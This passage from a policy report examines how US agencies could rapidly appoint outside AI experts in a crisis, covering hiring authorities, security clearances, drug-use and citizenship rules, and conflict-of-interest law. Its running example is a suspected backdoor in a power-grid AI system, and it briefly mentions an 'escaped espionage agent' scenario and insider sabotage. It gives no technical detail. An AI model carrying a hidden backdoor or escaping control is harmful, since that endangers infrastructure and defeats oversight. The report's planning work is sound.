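The route therefore suits the Pentagon's own AI emergencies, especially if the Pentagon appoints experts beforehand. It would do little for CISA or the Energy Department unless the Pentagon agreed to lend them an expert.

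The table compares the routes. The times are rough, and most of them leave out the wait for a security clearance.

| Route | Who can serve | Time to arrange | Who pays | Main limit on the work | Longest service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPA assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs | Usually three to six months | Agency, lender or both | No supervising federal staff | Two years, plus two |
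| Expert or consultant | People from any employer or none | Possibly short, but internal checks add time | Agency, unless the person waives pay | No work that regular staff do | No limit if intermittent |
| Schedule A: critical need | People from any employer or none | Possibly days or weeks | Agency | Must meet a critical need | 30 days, plus 30 |
| Schedule A: technical experts | People from any employer or none | Weeks or months | Agency | Consultation | No limit if under half time |
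| Schedule A: faculty | College and university faculty | Weeks or months | Agency | Scientific, professional or analytical work | 130 working days a year |
| Schedule A: exchange fellows | Depends on the programme | Longer if the programme is new | Agency | Depends on the programme | Four years |
| Direct hire | People in occupations OPM has approved | Days in rare cases | Agency | Duties of the advertised job | Can be permanent |
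| Highly qualified expert | People from outside the civil service | Varies | Pentagon | Pentagon work | Five years, plus one |

### Three experts in ten days

Suppose the Energy Department is investigating a suspected backdoor in the AI system that protects the power grid. Within ten days, it needs an engineer from a leading AI company, a professor who studies poisoned training data, and an independent researcher skilled at finding hidden triggers. It has no existing arrangement with any of them.

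The department's strategic hiring committee, which consists of political appointees according to FEDmanager's *Federal Hiring Changes*, must approve the posts before the department can fill them, unless they qualify for a national security exception. An official would have to find out on the first day whether they do.

The engineer is the hardest to appoint. She works for a for-profit company, so an IPA assignment is impossible. A critical-need appointment is probably the quickest option, and it would let her do the same work as the department's own staff. If her company wanted to keep paying her, she could serve as an unpaid expert instead, but the department's lawyers would first have to compare her duties with those of its employees. On either route, ethics officials would need to review her company shares, which could easily take up more of the ten days than the appointment itself.

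The professor fits the faculty provision of Schedule A, so the department can appoint him without negotiating with his university, although he would still have to arrange leave and find someone to teach his classes. An IPA assignment would make sense if the university insisted on keeping him on its payroll, but the agreement could take the whole ten days.

The independent researcher could come in through the critical-need provision or as a paid expert. No employer has to release him, so in that respect he is the easiest of the three to appoint. But he may have only a bachelor's degree and an unusual career. A personnel officer has to decide whether his work justifies a senior grade, and may not know anybody who can judge it. That might delay the appointment for a week, even though he is well known in his field.

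If senior officials push hard, the department might have all three on its payroll by day ten. They might still lack the clearances to see intelligence about the suspected attacker. They might also lack computers, since O'Brien and colleagues report that issuing equipment and setting up file access normally takes a few weeks. The department could start them on unclassified work, such as testing a copy of the model on a separate machine.

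If the department had begun a year earlier, it would have chosen different routes, because a critical-need appointment would have expired long before the crisis. The engineer could have held an unpaid expert appointment with no set hours, the professor an intermittent IPA assignment, and the researcher a paid expert appointment. All three would have kept doing their normal work. The department would already have reviewed their duties and financial interests, obtained their clearances and given them accounts.

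When the grid's defences failed, the department would mainly have to call the experts it had already prepared to appoint and check that nothing important had changed. The experts could plausibly start within a day or two. Preparing early would therefore save far more time than choosing the best legal route on the day.

It would not remove every problem. If the professor had moved to another university, his assignment would have ended. If the department had since hired its own backdoor specialists, the engineer's duties might overlap with theirs. All three experts would also hold their appointments with the Energy Department, so if the crisis struck a hospital network instead, the health department would have to borrow them or begin its own paperwork.

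### The people who do the hiring

All of these routes depend on officials who know how to use them. In fiscal year 2024, 26% of hiring managers did not know about their hiring flexibilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An official who has never made an expert appointment is unlikely to learn the rules quickly during an emergency, and may well choose a slower procedure that feels safer.

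Judging candidates is a separate problem, because three applicants with different skills might all describe themselves as AI security specialists. One protects chatbots from malicious prompts, another guards the computers that store model weights, and the third studies the computations inside models. Only the third has the main skill needed to find a backdoor, but a personnel officer could easily rank that applicant last for having the least federal experience.

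Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that hiring teams are also often short-staffed, even in normal times. The 2025 cuts probably made this worse. *New Hiring Initiatives Target Early-Career Talent* reports Pew Research Center findings that human resources was among the occupations with the largest reductions that year.

Staffing losses are also a problem at OPM, which must set up the AI reserve. In October 2026, its inspector general listed them among the agency's top management problems for the coming year, according to Federal News Network's *OPM staffing losses are still straining agency operations, watchdog finds* (2026).

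Agencies may also compete for the same person. Each normally does its own hiring, so in a crisis CISA, the Energy Department and the Pentagon could all try to recruit the same engineer at once. All three would have to wait while she compared their offers, and she might choose the best-known agency even if another needed her more.

For ordinary hiring, OPM wants agencies to make wider use of shared lists of candidates, like those for the Tech Force. In June, Kupor (2026) told agencies in *Current OPM Cross-Government Hiring Actions* that 3,529 qualified people were available, including 1,829 in technology. In July, OPM set a goal for agencies to make at least 60% of their outside hires for the competitive service from shared lists, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Prioritize Tech Talent in FY 2027 Hiring Plans*.

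Shared lists save agencies from testing the same person twice, but they do not determine where candidates are placed or guarantee that anyone is hired. The Presidential Management Fellows programme, which ended in 2025, also relied on OPM to vet candidates and on agencies to hire them. Over its last ten years, an average of half its finalists never got a federal position, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, which seems to have discouraged some from hiring.

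The institute suggests that OPM could match Tech Force recruits to agencies the way American hospitals and new doctors are matched, with both sides ranking their preferences. That could work well for an annual intake, but in an emergency it would be simpler for one official to decide which agency gets an engineer first.

The US Digital Corps, a small federal fellowship, offers a better model. The General Services Administration formally hired the fellows and then lent them to other agencies. A single employer could hire crisis experts the same way and move them between agencies as the emergency developed. O'Brien and colleagues warn that one central office could become a bottleneck if it had to hire everyone at once. That objection is serious if the office starts hiring after a crisis begins, but much weaker if it makes its appointments over the preceding year.

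### What changed in 2026

The administration has changed hiring practice more than the legal routes. In NSPM-11, the White House created no new hiring authority and did not specify which existing one OPM should use to appoint members of the planned AI reserve. Small Wars Journal (2026) predicted that OPM would need "creative authority", probably including special pay and hiring provisions, to make the reserve work.

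A new assessment requirement could slow emergency appointments. OPM's July guidance requires agencies to give all outside hires a validated technical assessment or use an alternative that OPM has approved, MeriTalk reported. The rule is sensible for permanent jobs, but if it also covers 30-day appointments, OPM should approve a quick alternative now, such as a review by two recognised specialists. Otherwise, an agency might have to design a test for a skill that none of its staff have.

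### Proposals for better routes

OPM could create a Schedule A authority specifically for AI crisis experts. O'Brien and colleagues list this among the steps the government could take within months and without Congress. As a precedent, OPM took only about two months after President Biden's October 2023 order on AI to authorise temporary Schedule A appointments for people carrying out the order.

A good new authority would combine the best features of the existing provisions. It would let agencies appoint people from any employer, keep them on call and assign them any technical work the crisis required, including work that permanent staff already do. Appointments should also be able to last longer than 60 days. OPM could not do much about pay, which is largely set by statute, and a new authority would not speed up security clearances. Still, OPM could create one quickly and at little expense,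 so there is little reason to wait for something better.

O'Brien and colleagues prefer a new law. Congress could exempt AI crisis experts from the normal rules on appointment, pay and dismissal, and could give this hiring authority to every agency or only a few. Such laws can be very short. Congress used roughly one sentence of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2023 to let the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions.

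O'Brien and colleagues also argue that one clearly labelled authority would save hiring teams from comparing several imperfect ones, and would encourage agencies to recruit people before a crisis. The counterargument is that agencies already neglect many of their powers. They acknowledge that managers can be wary of new authorities, but think managers would use one with such a narrow purpose. That may be too hopeful unless Congress also provides money and makes someone responsible for using it. The strongest reason for a law is that only Congress can make large changes to pay.

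Another proposal is to open the IPA to for-profit companies. The Pentagon already has a similar scheme, the Public-Private Talent Exchange, which lets company employees work there temporarily. Congress approved it in the defence policy act for fiscal year 2017. Extending the scheme to civilian agencies would let them borrow engineers from AI companies for almost any technical task and share the costs with those companies.

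The main worry is corporate influence. An engineer on loan from an AI company might help investigate a failure in her employer's model, or see a competitor's secrets. Senator Chuck Grassley has already reviewed the IPA programme over concerns about privately employed people in government roles. O'Brien and colleagues reply that crisis experts would do short technical jobs and not write regulations. They suggest Congress could add time limits, require agencies to report each use and forbid these experts from making policy.

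Those safeguards would help, but technical findings can also be worth a great deal to a company. For example, an investigation's finding on whether a model or its operator caused a disaster may determine who pays for the damage. Even if the engineer had no say over policy, an agency would need someone independent to check her conclusions.

O'Brien and colleagues also consider limiting the new loans to declared emergencies, but point out that an agency could not prepare if it had to wait for an emergency to begin before signing an agreement. Congress would do better to limit the kinds of work and the length of service.

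Opening the IPA to companies would probably achieve less than it appears to. An agency can already appoint a company engineer as an unpaid expert while her employer keeps paying her. The reform would give the agency more freedom in assigning her duties and a formal way to split the cost with her employer, but it would still require an agreement with the company, and those agreements are one reason IPA assignments take so long. A new Schedule A authority would give the agency that freedom over her duties sooner.

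Specialist recruiters may be the most useful investment, although they get less attention than new laws. O'Brien and colleagues want agencies to hire talent managers who understand the field, train their existing staff and get to know the places where AI security specialists work. The bipartisan "AI Talent" bill, introduced in December 2025, is meant to help federal hiring teams assess AI candidates, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

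Even five or six such recruiters, working for the whole government, could make a large difference. They could ask specialists at CAISI and the national laboratories to interview candidates in advance, record what each candidate can do, and choose a legal route for each appointment. They would also learn which companies and universities are likely to release people. A recruiter who already knew the independent researcher's work could settle his grade in an afternoon.

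## Security clearances, citizenship and past drug use

An agency that appoints an AI expert within a week may still have to wait months before it can show that person classified information. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026 that contractors seeking their first Top Secret clearance waited an average of 243 days. Most non-citizens cannot get a clearance, and recent drug use can rule out citizens who would otherwise qualify.

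### Four decisions that people call a clearance

People often use the word "clearance" for several separate decisions. For example, a CISA job notice calls for "a security clearance suitable for Federal employment", which confuses permission to see classified information with fitness for the job.

The government judges a candidate's suitability for a job by their conduct, such as criminal offences or lies on an application. Even experts who will never see classified information go through some version of this check.

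Eligibility for classified information is a separate decision. The Secret level covers information whose release could seriously damage national security, and Top Secret covers information that could do exceptionally grave damage. Eligible people still see only the classified information their work requires.

Some intelligence, called sensitive compartmented information (SCI), has extra protection because it could reveal a spy or a method of intercepting messages. Even a person with a Top Secret clearance needs further approval to see it. In the power-grid scenario, the evidence that a foreign state planted the backdoor might well be SCI.

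Some agencies also do their own vetting. The NSA and the CIA use polygraph tests, so the NSA could turn away an engineer whom the Energy Department had already cleared.

Decisions on Top Secret eligibility, SCI access and the Energy Department's "Q" clearance rely on much of the same evidence. Under the government's new three-tier system, one high-tier investigation can support all three, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025).

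### An engineer's 243 days

Suppose an agency starts the Top Secret clearance process on 1 January 2027 for an American engineer at an AI company who has never held a clearance. If each stage took the September average time, she would finish the forms and fingerprints around 21 January. Investigators would check records and interview her relatives, colleagues and neighbours until about 28 April. Adjudicators would weigh the results and reach a decision around 1 September.

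SCI approval or a polygraph could make the wait longer. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a Top Secret clearance with SCI access takes at least six months, and often a year or more.

| Step | Average time | What can happen at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Forms and fingerprints | 20 days | Appointment paperwork, ordering a computer |
| Preliminary check for starting work | 24 days | The full investigation |
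| Investigation | 97 days | Unclassified work, or classified work with interim access |
| Clearance decision | 126 days | The final suitability decision |
| SCI approval | Varies | Some of the steps above, since it uses the same investigation |
| Polygraph, at agencies that use one | Varies | The investigation, if an examiner is free |

The 24-day figure comes from the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) and covers high-risk posts. The council, which coordinates vetting across the government, gets this data only from agencies that choose to report it.

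The agency might clear the engineer sooner if it appointed her as an employee than if she worked as a contractor. Across the government, the fastest 90% of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, took an average of 148 days from start to finish in early 2026. That was down from 220 days in the summer of 2025 but nearly twice the council's target of 75.

This average may be a poor guide to her own case, though. ClearanceJobs' *A simple data change could transform the security clearance process* (2026) points out that the council's figures combine civilians and contractors with a very large number of military recruits. They also leave out the slowest tenth of cases. An AI researcher who has worked with colleagues in several countries could easily fall into that tenth.

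Older figures are even less reliable. GAO found that 86% of the 2024 timeliness figures it examined were inaccurate. Much of what agencies told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the wait, mostly because of a faulty calculation method that officials say they have since corrected.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, conducts about 95% of federal background investigations. It cut its backlog from 259,000 cases in 2024 to 101,000 in early 2026, but the backlog had risen to 121,000 by the summer. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives a figure above 152,000, which seems to include more kinds of cases. The council attributes the recent rise partly to a surge in requests from the military and other agencies.

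DCSA hopes automation will speed up background checks. It said in June that AI was taking them from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026). That probably refers to individual steps in the process, since the average high-risk investigation still took 82 days that quarter.

### The queue at CISA

CISA's hiring drive is an example of these delays. In June 2026, the agency expected to send about 180 tentative job offers by the end of the month, as part of a plan to hire 329 people, MeriTalk reported. On 9 September, about 250 recruits whom CISA had already screened had tentative offers but no official start date because they were waiting for their clearances, according to *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026).

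CISA has not said when each recruit entered the queue, but those who received offers in June had waited 10 to 13 weeks by then. That is close to the government's 85-day average for moderate-risk cases, which include Secret clearances, and much shorter than the average for Top Secret. The recruits' wait may therefore be normal.

CISA's own staffing problems probably slowed its hiring further, since an agency short of security staff takes longer to hire everyone else. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the offices handling tasks such as clearances were overworked, and that the acting director, Nick Andersen, had made filling jobs in those offices a priority.

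IBTimes UK reported that the White House later said CISA had added more than 200 people, but it is unclear how many came from the September queue. If the grid's defences had failed in early September, CISA would have needed special permission to show a classified report to any of the 250.

### Working before the clearance arrives

The council estimates that about 80% of new staff start before the final decision, after a preliminary determination based on clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick record checks. They usually still need an interim clearance to see classified information.

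*SEAD 8 Temporary Eligibility*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets the rules for interim clearances. According to the National Security Law Firm, an agency can grant one when the investigation has begun, the first checks raise no serious concerns and the agency needs the person immediately. The agency can withdraw the clearance at any time.

Experts told O'Brien and colleagues that interim clearances can save several months, and one interviewee said the Pentagon was moving towards issuing them within days or weeks. But some agencies rarely use them, and others impose so many restrictions that holders can do little useful work. Interim clearances also give no access to some kinds of information. *Interim security clearances*, a guide on Military.com, lists NATO information, restricted data (mostly nuclear secrets) and material used to protect government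 communications.

Incentives may be part of the problem, because an official who grants interim access to a spy will probably lose their job, whereas making an expert wait three months is normal procedure.

The same directive permits one-time access, which an agency can use to brief an outsider for a single day. An agency could use it to ask a specialist whether a piece of intelligence makes technical sense, but it would not be enough for an investigation that lasts several weeks.

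In the most serious emergencies, Executive Order 13526 lets agencies disclose classified information to people without clearances if necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. Agencies must keep the amount of information and the number of recipients to a minimum. The Department of Homeland Security has its own procedure for these disclosures, which it updated in a rule (DHS, 2014).

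The energy secretary has a narrower power for grid security emergencies. According to the text on FindLaw, the law permits temporary classified access for key staff of any organisation that must carry out the secretary's emergency measures. That would cover grid operators' engineers, but perhaps not staff at the company that built the AI model, and probably not an independent researcher.

Few officials are likely to have practised using these powers, and those who haven't may hesitate to use them. Agencies could decide now who can approve a disclosure. They could also prepare the confidentiality agreement and rehearse the process with an invented secret.

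### Moving between agencies

ODNI's *Reciprocity of Background Investigations and National Security Adjudications* (2018) requires agencies to accept each other's background investigations and clearance decisions, with some exceptions. Transferring a clearance within the Pentagon takes up to two days. O'Brien and colleagues report that it can take weeks or months elsewhere, even when the person already has a higher clearance than the new job requires.

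In GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2024), 28 of 31 agencies said their computer systems sometimes lacked the information needed to accept another agency's clearance. Some also distrusted other agencies' vetting, and some had trouble getting into the secure facilities and systems that hold the records. GAO made six recommendations to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which had carried out none of them by December 2025.

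An agency that borrowed an on-call specialist from another department might spend the first week trying to confirm the specialist's clearance. A trial transfer once a year would reveal such problems early.

The government used to reinvestigate people with clearances every few years. Now it mostly uses continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert security staff to possible problems. This suits reservists, whose clearances can stay current through years of ordinary work.

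But someone has to resolve the alerts, and the number of cases needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained at a meeting with DCSA that an open alert can stop a cleared employee from joining a new project, and that DCSA has no clear deadline for resolving it. An alert about an unpaid bill could therefore keep a reservist from helping in an emergency.

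Continuous vetting is also incomplete. By mid-2026, agencies had enrolled 78% of the workforce it is meant to cover, but only 54% of people in "public trust" posts, where misconduct could damage confidence in the government without harming national security.

### The citizenship rule

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance. This excludes a large share of new AI researchers, since non-citizens received 59% of the AI doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

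The main exception, under Executive Order 12968, lets an agency with a compelling reason give a non-citizen with special expertise limited access to classified information for a specific project. The person can see only information at a level that the United States would release to their country of citizenship, and investigators must be able to check the past ten years of their life. A British citizen might qualify, but a Chinese citizen almost certainly would not, however long they had lived in the United States.

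The exception also requires an investigation, so it would be little help to an agency that began after the crisis did.

Some of these graduates will later become citizens, but those on student visas must first become permanent residents, and permanent residents usually have to wait five years before applying for citizenship. The rule therefore affects recent graduates most, and they may know the newest methods best.

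Immigrants who have become citizens may still wait longer for a clearance than colleagues born in the United States, because adjudicators also consider whether a foreign government could put pressure on an applicant through relatives abroad.

### Past drug use

The current rules on drug use come from the Director of National Intelligence's national guidelines for clearance decisions, which took effect in June 2017. The Department of Energy reprints them in its regulations. Adjudicators weigh drug use against the rest of a person's life, and the guidelines set no fixed period after which it no longer counts.

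O'Brien and colleagues report that, in practice, agencies often treat illegal drug use within the past 365 days as disqualifying. Some agencies also tolerate almost no earlier use, while others may disregard use from several years ago.

Cannabis causes particular confusion because most states now permit some use of it while federal law still restricts it. Under guidance the Director of National Intelligence issued in 2021, past recreational use is relevant but not decisive. However, a law known as the Bond Amendment forbids agencies from clearing addicts or people who currently use drugs unlawfully, and it allows no waivers for them.

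An engineer in San Francisco who bought cannabis legally under California law last month probably cannot get a clearance now, but might get one in a year or two if she stops.

Several experts told O'Brien and colleagues that these standards exclude or discourage valuable people, especially from Silicon Valley. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it for AI specialists. Counting refusals would miss people who never applied. The Performance Accountability Council says many qualified candidates have given up on government work because of vetting, but it blames delays and paperwork. An anonymous survey of a few hundred specialists would be a cheap way to find out how much the drug rules matter.

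Cannabis rules could matter more for reservists than for ordinary employees, because reservists would have to avoid the drug for years while working in private jobs, and the government might never call them up.

### The case for strict vetting

Responders to an AI emergency could have access to a model's weights, passwords for critical infrastructure and intelligence about how the United States detected an attack. One disloyal specialist could copy the weights, leave a second backdoor while removing the first, or misdirect the investigation. Government staff might not notice, because they would have called in the specialist for skills they lacked.

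A hurried surge would make infiltration easier. A foreign state that plants a backdoor in the power grid can work out which few specialists the government will need when the backdoor is triggered. It could spend years befriending one of them, or threaten a specialist's family abroad, and then choose the day of the attack. If officials skipped full background investigations because of the emergency, the state's agent could gain access without passing one.

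The Manhattan Project quickly assembled scientists to build the first atomic bomb, and at least two of them gave details of it to the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs came with a British team whose vetting the Americans had accepted, and Theodore Hall was recruited from Harvard at 18. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee that advises on protecting secrets in industry, a speaker recalled the "thorough infiltration" of government, industry and academia by Soviet spies.

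Fuchs's case is also a good argument against automatic reciprocity, because an agency that distrusts another's vetting may be right, though it may also be causing needless delay.

Strict vetting sometimes fails. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow. His case supports monitoring people after they get a clearance more than it supports checking them less carefully beforehand. During a crisis response, agencies could also require two people to approve any change to a live system or any copy of model weights.

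The case for strict vetting is strongest where responders would handle secret intelligence, model weights or live infrastructure, and much weaker for someone testing a public model on an isolated computer. It also gives little reason to reject an applicant who used cannabis two years ago and admits it. Hidden drug use is more dangerous because a foreign agent could use it for blackmail, and harsh rules give people a reason to hide it.

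### Ways to shorten the wait

Clearing experts before a crisis is the best remedy, because it saves months without skipping any checks. O'Brien and colleagues recommend it, and ARI wants Congress to fund a reserve of experts who already have clearances. A first Top Secret clearance costs an agency a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 people would cost more than $2.5 million, which is a lot for CAISI but very little for the Pentagon.

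The government already clears some outsiders in advance. The Department of Homeland Security's *Private Sector Clearance Program, Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* describes its programme for private-sector partners. According to PolicyRisk, the law requires the homeland security secretary to let infrastructure operators, and others the secretary selects, apply for clearances. That wording seems broad enough to include AI specialists at companies and universities.

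But people cleared in advance have to maintain their clearances. They have to report certain foreign contacts and travel, which is a nuisance for researchers who attend conferences abroad. A contractor who has gone more than 24 months without access to classified information needs a new clearance.

Hiring more investigators, which O'Brien and colleagues also propose, would have a limited effect. In the September figures for contractors, the investigation took 97 days and the decision that followed took 126. If DCSA halved investigation times and changed nothing else, a Top Secret clearance would still take more than six months.

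New money should therefore pay for adjudicators as well. Agencies could also make more use of eVetting, a service that automates decisions in simple cases. The council says eVetting gets people to work weeks faster, but only 39 of the 68 agencies it is meant for had adopted it by mid-2026.

O'Brien and colleagues also propose moving AI security specialists to the front of the queue in an emergency. Other applicants would wait longer, but a few hundred specialists would hardly affect a backlog of 121,000 cases. Jay Clayton, who oversees clearance policy, and Scott Kupor, who oversees suitability policy, are well placed to set this up, and both belong to the president's Super Intelligence Force.

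The simplest reform on drug use would be a common look-back period across agencies, so that an applicant's chances depended less on where they applied. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a shorter period for highly qualified AI specialists, or waivers when an agency explains in writing why it needs a particular person. The Bond Amendment would still exclude current users. These changes would cost little, but we would need better evidence to estimate how many specialists they would bring in.

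Agencies can also divide the work so that some experts need no clearance. In the grid case, uncleared specialists could test an isolated copy of the model while cleared staff studied the intelligence about the attacker. If the cleared staff suspected from the intelligence that a certain pattern of network traffic triggered the backdoor, they could ask the specialists to test it without explaining why. Non-citizens could also do the uncleared work if the agency had a lawful way to engage them.

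This approach would work less well when the AI system itself is secret, as in the scenarios about the Pentagon's threat monitor and the escaped espionage agent. Even in the grid case, the model could reveal weaknesses useful to an attacker. The agency would still need to check each specialist's identity, employer and foreign ties, and keep the copy on a computer they could not take home.

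## Conflicts of interest and employers' willingness to lend staff

An engineer with a Top Secret clearance may still be unable to join an investigation because of the shares she owns or the company she works for. Federal ethics laws limit what officials can do when a decision could affect their own finances, even if they serve for only a week. Her employer may also be reluctant to release her, since it will probably need its best engineers in the same emergency.

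### Three criminal laws

Three sections of the federal criminal code cause most of the difficulty. Violating any of them can lead to a prison sentence, of up to five years if the violation was wilful.

Section 208 bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own finances. According to the Federal Labor Relations Authority's *Conflict of Interest Statues*, the ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer, or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job.

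The ban applies only to a "particular matter", meaning a decision or action focused on specific people or organisations, or on a clearly defined group of them. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of an invasion of a US ally. The general American response is not a particular matter because it affects every part of society, but a decision about closing one oil pipeline in the war zone is. By the same reasoning, an engineer from an AI company could probably help plan the country's overall response to an attack on the power grid, but examining one developer's model would be a particular matter.

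Her part in the work must also be significant, though investigating or giving advice can qualify. The effect on her finances must be a real possibility, but its size doesn't matter.

Section 209 is the law that stops an AI company from topping up an ordinary employee's federal salary.

Section 207 applies after people leave government. If they worked on a matter involving specific parties, they can never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence that matter. If the matter was only under their responsibility during their last year, the ban lasts two years.

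The Congressional Research Service's *Post-Employment, "Revolving Door," Laws for Federal Personnel* (2014) explains that these laws mostly restrict lobbying and similar contacts. The engineer could therefore return to her company and even help repair the model she had investigated. But she could not ask the Energy Department to treat the company leniently over the same incident. She also could not serve as the company's expert witness in that matter unless a court ordered it.

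Some employers are more cautious than the law requires. O'Brien and colleagues report that MIT's lawyers tell staff that working on a matter as a special government employee will rule out working on it at MIT afterwards. A researcher who studies backdoors might reasonably worry that two weeks of government service would force her to give up a research project.

Section 207 has an exception for people who contact the government only to supply scientific or technical information, if they follow procedures the agency accepts. Agencies could write those procedures now so returning experts would know what they could discuss.

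### An engineer with unvested shares

Suppose the Energy Department wants an engineer to examine the grid's AI defence system, which her own company built. Much of her pay is in restricted stock units, which are shares she will receive over several years if she stays.

According to *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024), from the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees these rules, the potential conflict begins when she receives her stock units, even if none has vested. If investigators blamed the model, her company could lose contracts or face lawsuits, so she could not take part without a waiver.

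The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the exemption for small holdings from $5,000 to $15,000. The exemption covers only publicly traded securities. Shares in a company that is not on a stock exchange do not qualify at any value, and neither do stock units or options.

Selling all her shares would not solve the problem either, because section 208 treats her employer's financial interests as her own for as long as she works there. O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on shares, but employment is the harder problem for reservists because they keep their jobs by definition. Even a professor who owns no shares could have a conflict if the developer was paying his university for research and the investigation would affect that contract.

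The engineer would have more freedom if a rival had built the model. Ethics officials would ask whether her findings could directly affect her own company. They may decide that they could if the company sells a competing defence system and would probably win the contract. If it sells only chatbots, the connection is probably too speculative. But she would have a conflict if her husband owned shares in the rival or if she was discussing a job there. Such discussions are quite likely because researchers in the industry change employers so often.

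So section 208 may allow her to examine a competitor's model, even though she could learn things from it that her own company would want to know. Another criminal law forbids officials to disclose trade secrets, but she will still remember what she saw when she returns to her company.

### Special government employees

An agency can reduce some of these restrictions by making the engineer a special government employee (SGE), once it has found a legal way to appoint her. It does not need approval from OPM or the Office of Government Ethics to do this, and it can have any number of SGEs.

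Before she starts, the agency must estimate in good faith that she will serve no more than 130 days in the next 365. If an emergency unexpectedly lasts longer, she remains an SGE for the rest of that period, after which the agency must reconsider her status. Any day she receives pay or does more than trivial work counts toward the 130, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025), so training exercises would probably use up some of her days.

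The main benefit of special government employee (SGE) status is that section 209 does not apply, so SGEs can keep their company salaries as well as their federal pay. They also have more freedom to accept fees for teaching, speaking and writing.

Special government employee (SGE) status lets an expert on loan keep her employer's salary, but she still cannot work on matters that affect her finances, including the value of her shares. She is also permanently barred from later representing others in matters she worked on.

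The 60-day limit may matter more to volunteers than the better-known 130-day limit. An SGE who has served no more than 60 days in the past year can represent her company before her own agency on matters she has not worked on. Once she exceeds 60 days, she cannot represent it on any matter pending at that agency. Highly paid SGEs who serve less than 60 days also avoid the one-year ban on lobbying their old agency. An agency that wants company engineers to volunteer should plan to release them before they reach 60 days.

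But short service is less open to public scrutiny. SGEs must publish their financial interests only if they rank above GS-15 and serve for more than 60 days, according to the *SGE Ethics Enforcement Reform Act of 2025* (2025), a summary by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office of her bill to tighten the rules. The summary cites Anita Dunn, an adviser to President Biden who drew criticism for taking a low salary that may have let her avoid disclosure.

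### What an agency can do within days

The table shows the options for the engineer whose own company built the grid model. The times are rough estimates.

| Option | Time needed | Could she then examine her company's model? |
|---|---|---|
| Recusal: she stays out of matters that create a conflict | Less than a day | No, but she could do other work |
| Waiver: an official permits her to work despite the conflict | Days, if the paperwork is ready | Yes, but it would be hard to justify |
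| Selling shares she already owns | Days if there is a public market | No, while she works for the company |
| Early vesting, followed by a sale | Weeks or more | No, while she works for the company |
| Resigning and forfeiting unvested shares | Days | Possibly, with special permission and after selling any vested shares |
| Blind trust: an independent trustee manages her investments | Weeks or months | No |
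| Information barrier: the agency keeps her away from certain files and decisions | Days, if the agency has planned it | No, but it makes partial recusal safer |

Recusal is the quickest way to handle a conflict of interest, and it works well if the agency has other experts. A reserve could keep a list of the companies that each member must avoid. If its members came from enough different employers, it could usually find someone with no connection to the developer involved.

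A waiver under section 208 would be hard to justify for an engineer who receives $300,000 in company shares every year. She must disclose her interest in full, and the official who appoints her must decide in writing, before she starts, that the interest is too small to be likely to affect her integrity.

For special government employees (SGEs) on federal advisory committees, the law uses a more practical test of whether the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict. Congress could extend this test to crisis experts. An official could then acknowledge a serious conflict and explain why the agency needed the expert anyway. I would be wary of using that power without an independent check on the expert's findings.

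Selling shares can also bring an immediate tax bill, because SGEs are excluded from the law that lets most officials postpone the tax when they sell investments to avoid a conflict. If the engineer has left the company, an early vesting payout worth more than $10,000 may bar her for two years from matters in which the company is a party. The Office of Government Ethics makes an allowance for companies that already treat other departing staff the same way. A blind trust is even less useful in an emergency, because she would know it held her original shares until the trustee sold them.

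### The waiver for David Sacks

The best-known recent ethics waiver for an AI official went to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who oversaw AI and cryptocurrency policy at the White House as a special government employee (SGE). On 5 March 2025, the administration allowed him to work on policy for the digital-asset industry as a whole despite his investments in it, according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*.

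Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that government support for the crypto industry would enrich people who already owned digital assets, according to Axios' *Elizabeth Warren asks Trump's crypto czar for public disclosures* (2025). In September 2025, she and other Democrats asked whether David Sacks, Trump's AI and crypto czar, had exceeded the 130-day limit on his government service, according to Nextgov's *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025).

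The White House argued in the waiver that Sacks and his firm had already sold more than $200 million of digital-asset investments and that his remaining interests were too small to affect his work. He resigned in March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, according to *AI Villains and the Trump Administration*, a profile by the Revolving Door Project, which opposes him.

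Sacks shaped policy for over a year, whereas a crisis expert would do technical work for a few weeks. His waiver also covered rules for a whole industry, so the same wording would not let an engineer investigate a single company. But the dispute is a warning for anyone designing a reserve around SGE status, because the public may already associate that status with wealthy insiders. Agencies only have to release these waivers on request. Publishing every reservist's waiver automatically would be an easy way to build trust.

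### Why an employer might refuse

In a crisis, the government would be asking AI companies for engineers when those engineers were hardest to spare. If a company's model fails, the company will want its best engineers to find the fault, protect other customers and answer its lawyers' questions. Its competitors will be busy checking their own models for the same problem.

Universities have similar concerns. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in normal times and with plenty of notice. A university could also recall someone on an IPA assignment during the crisis.

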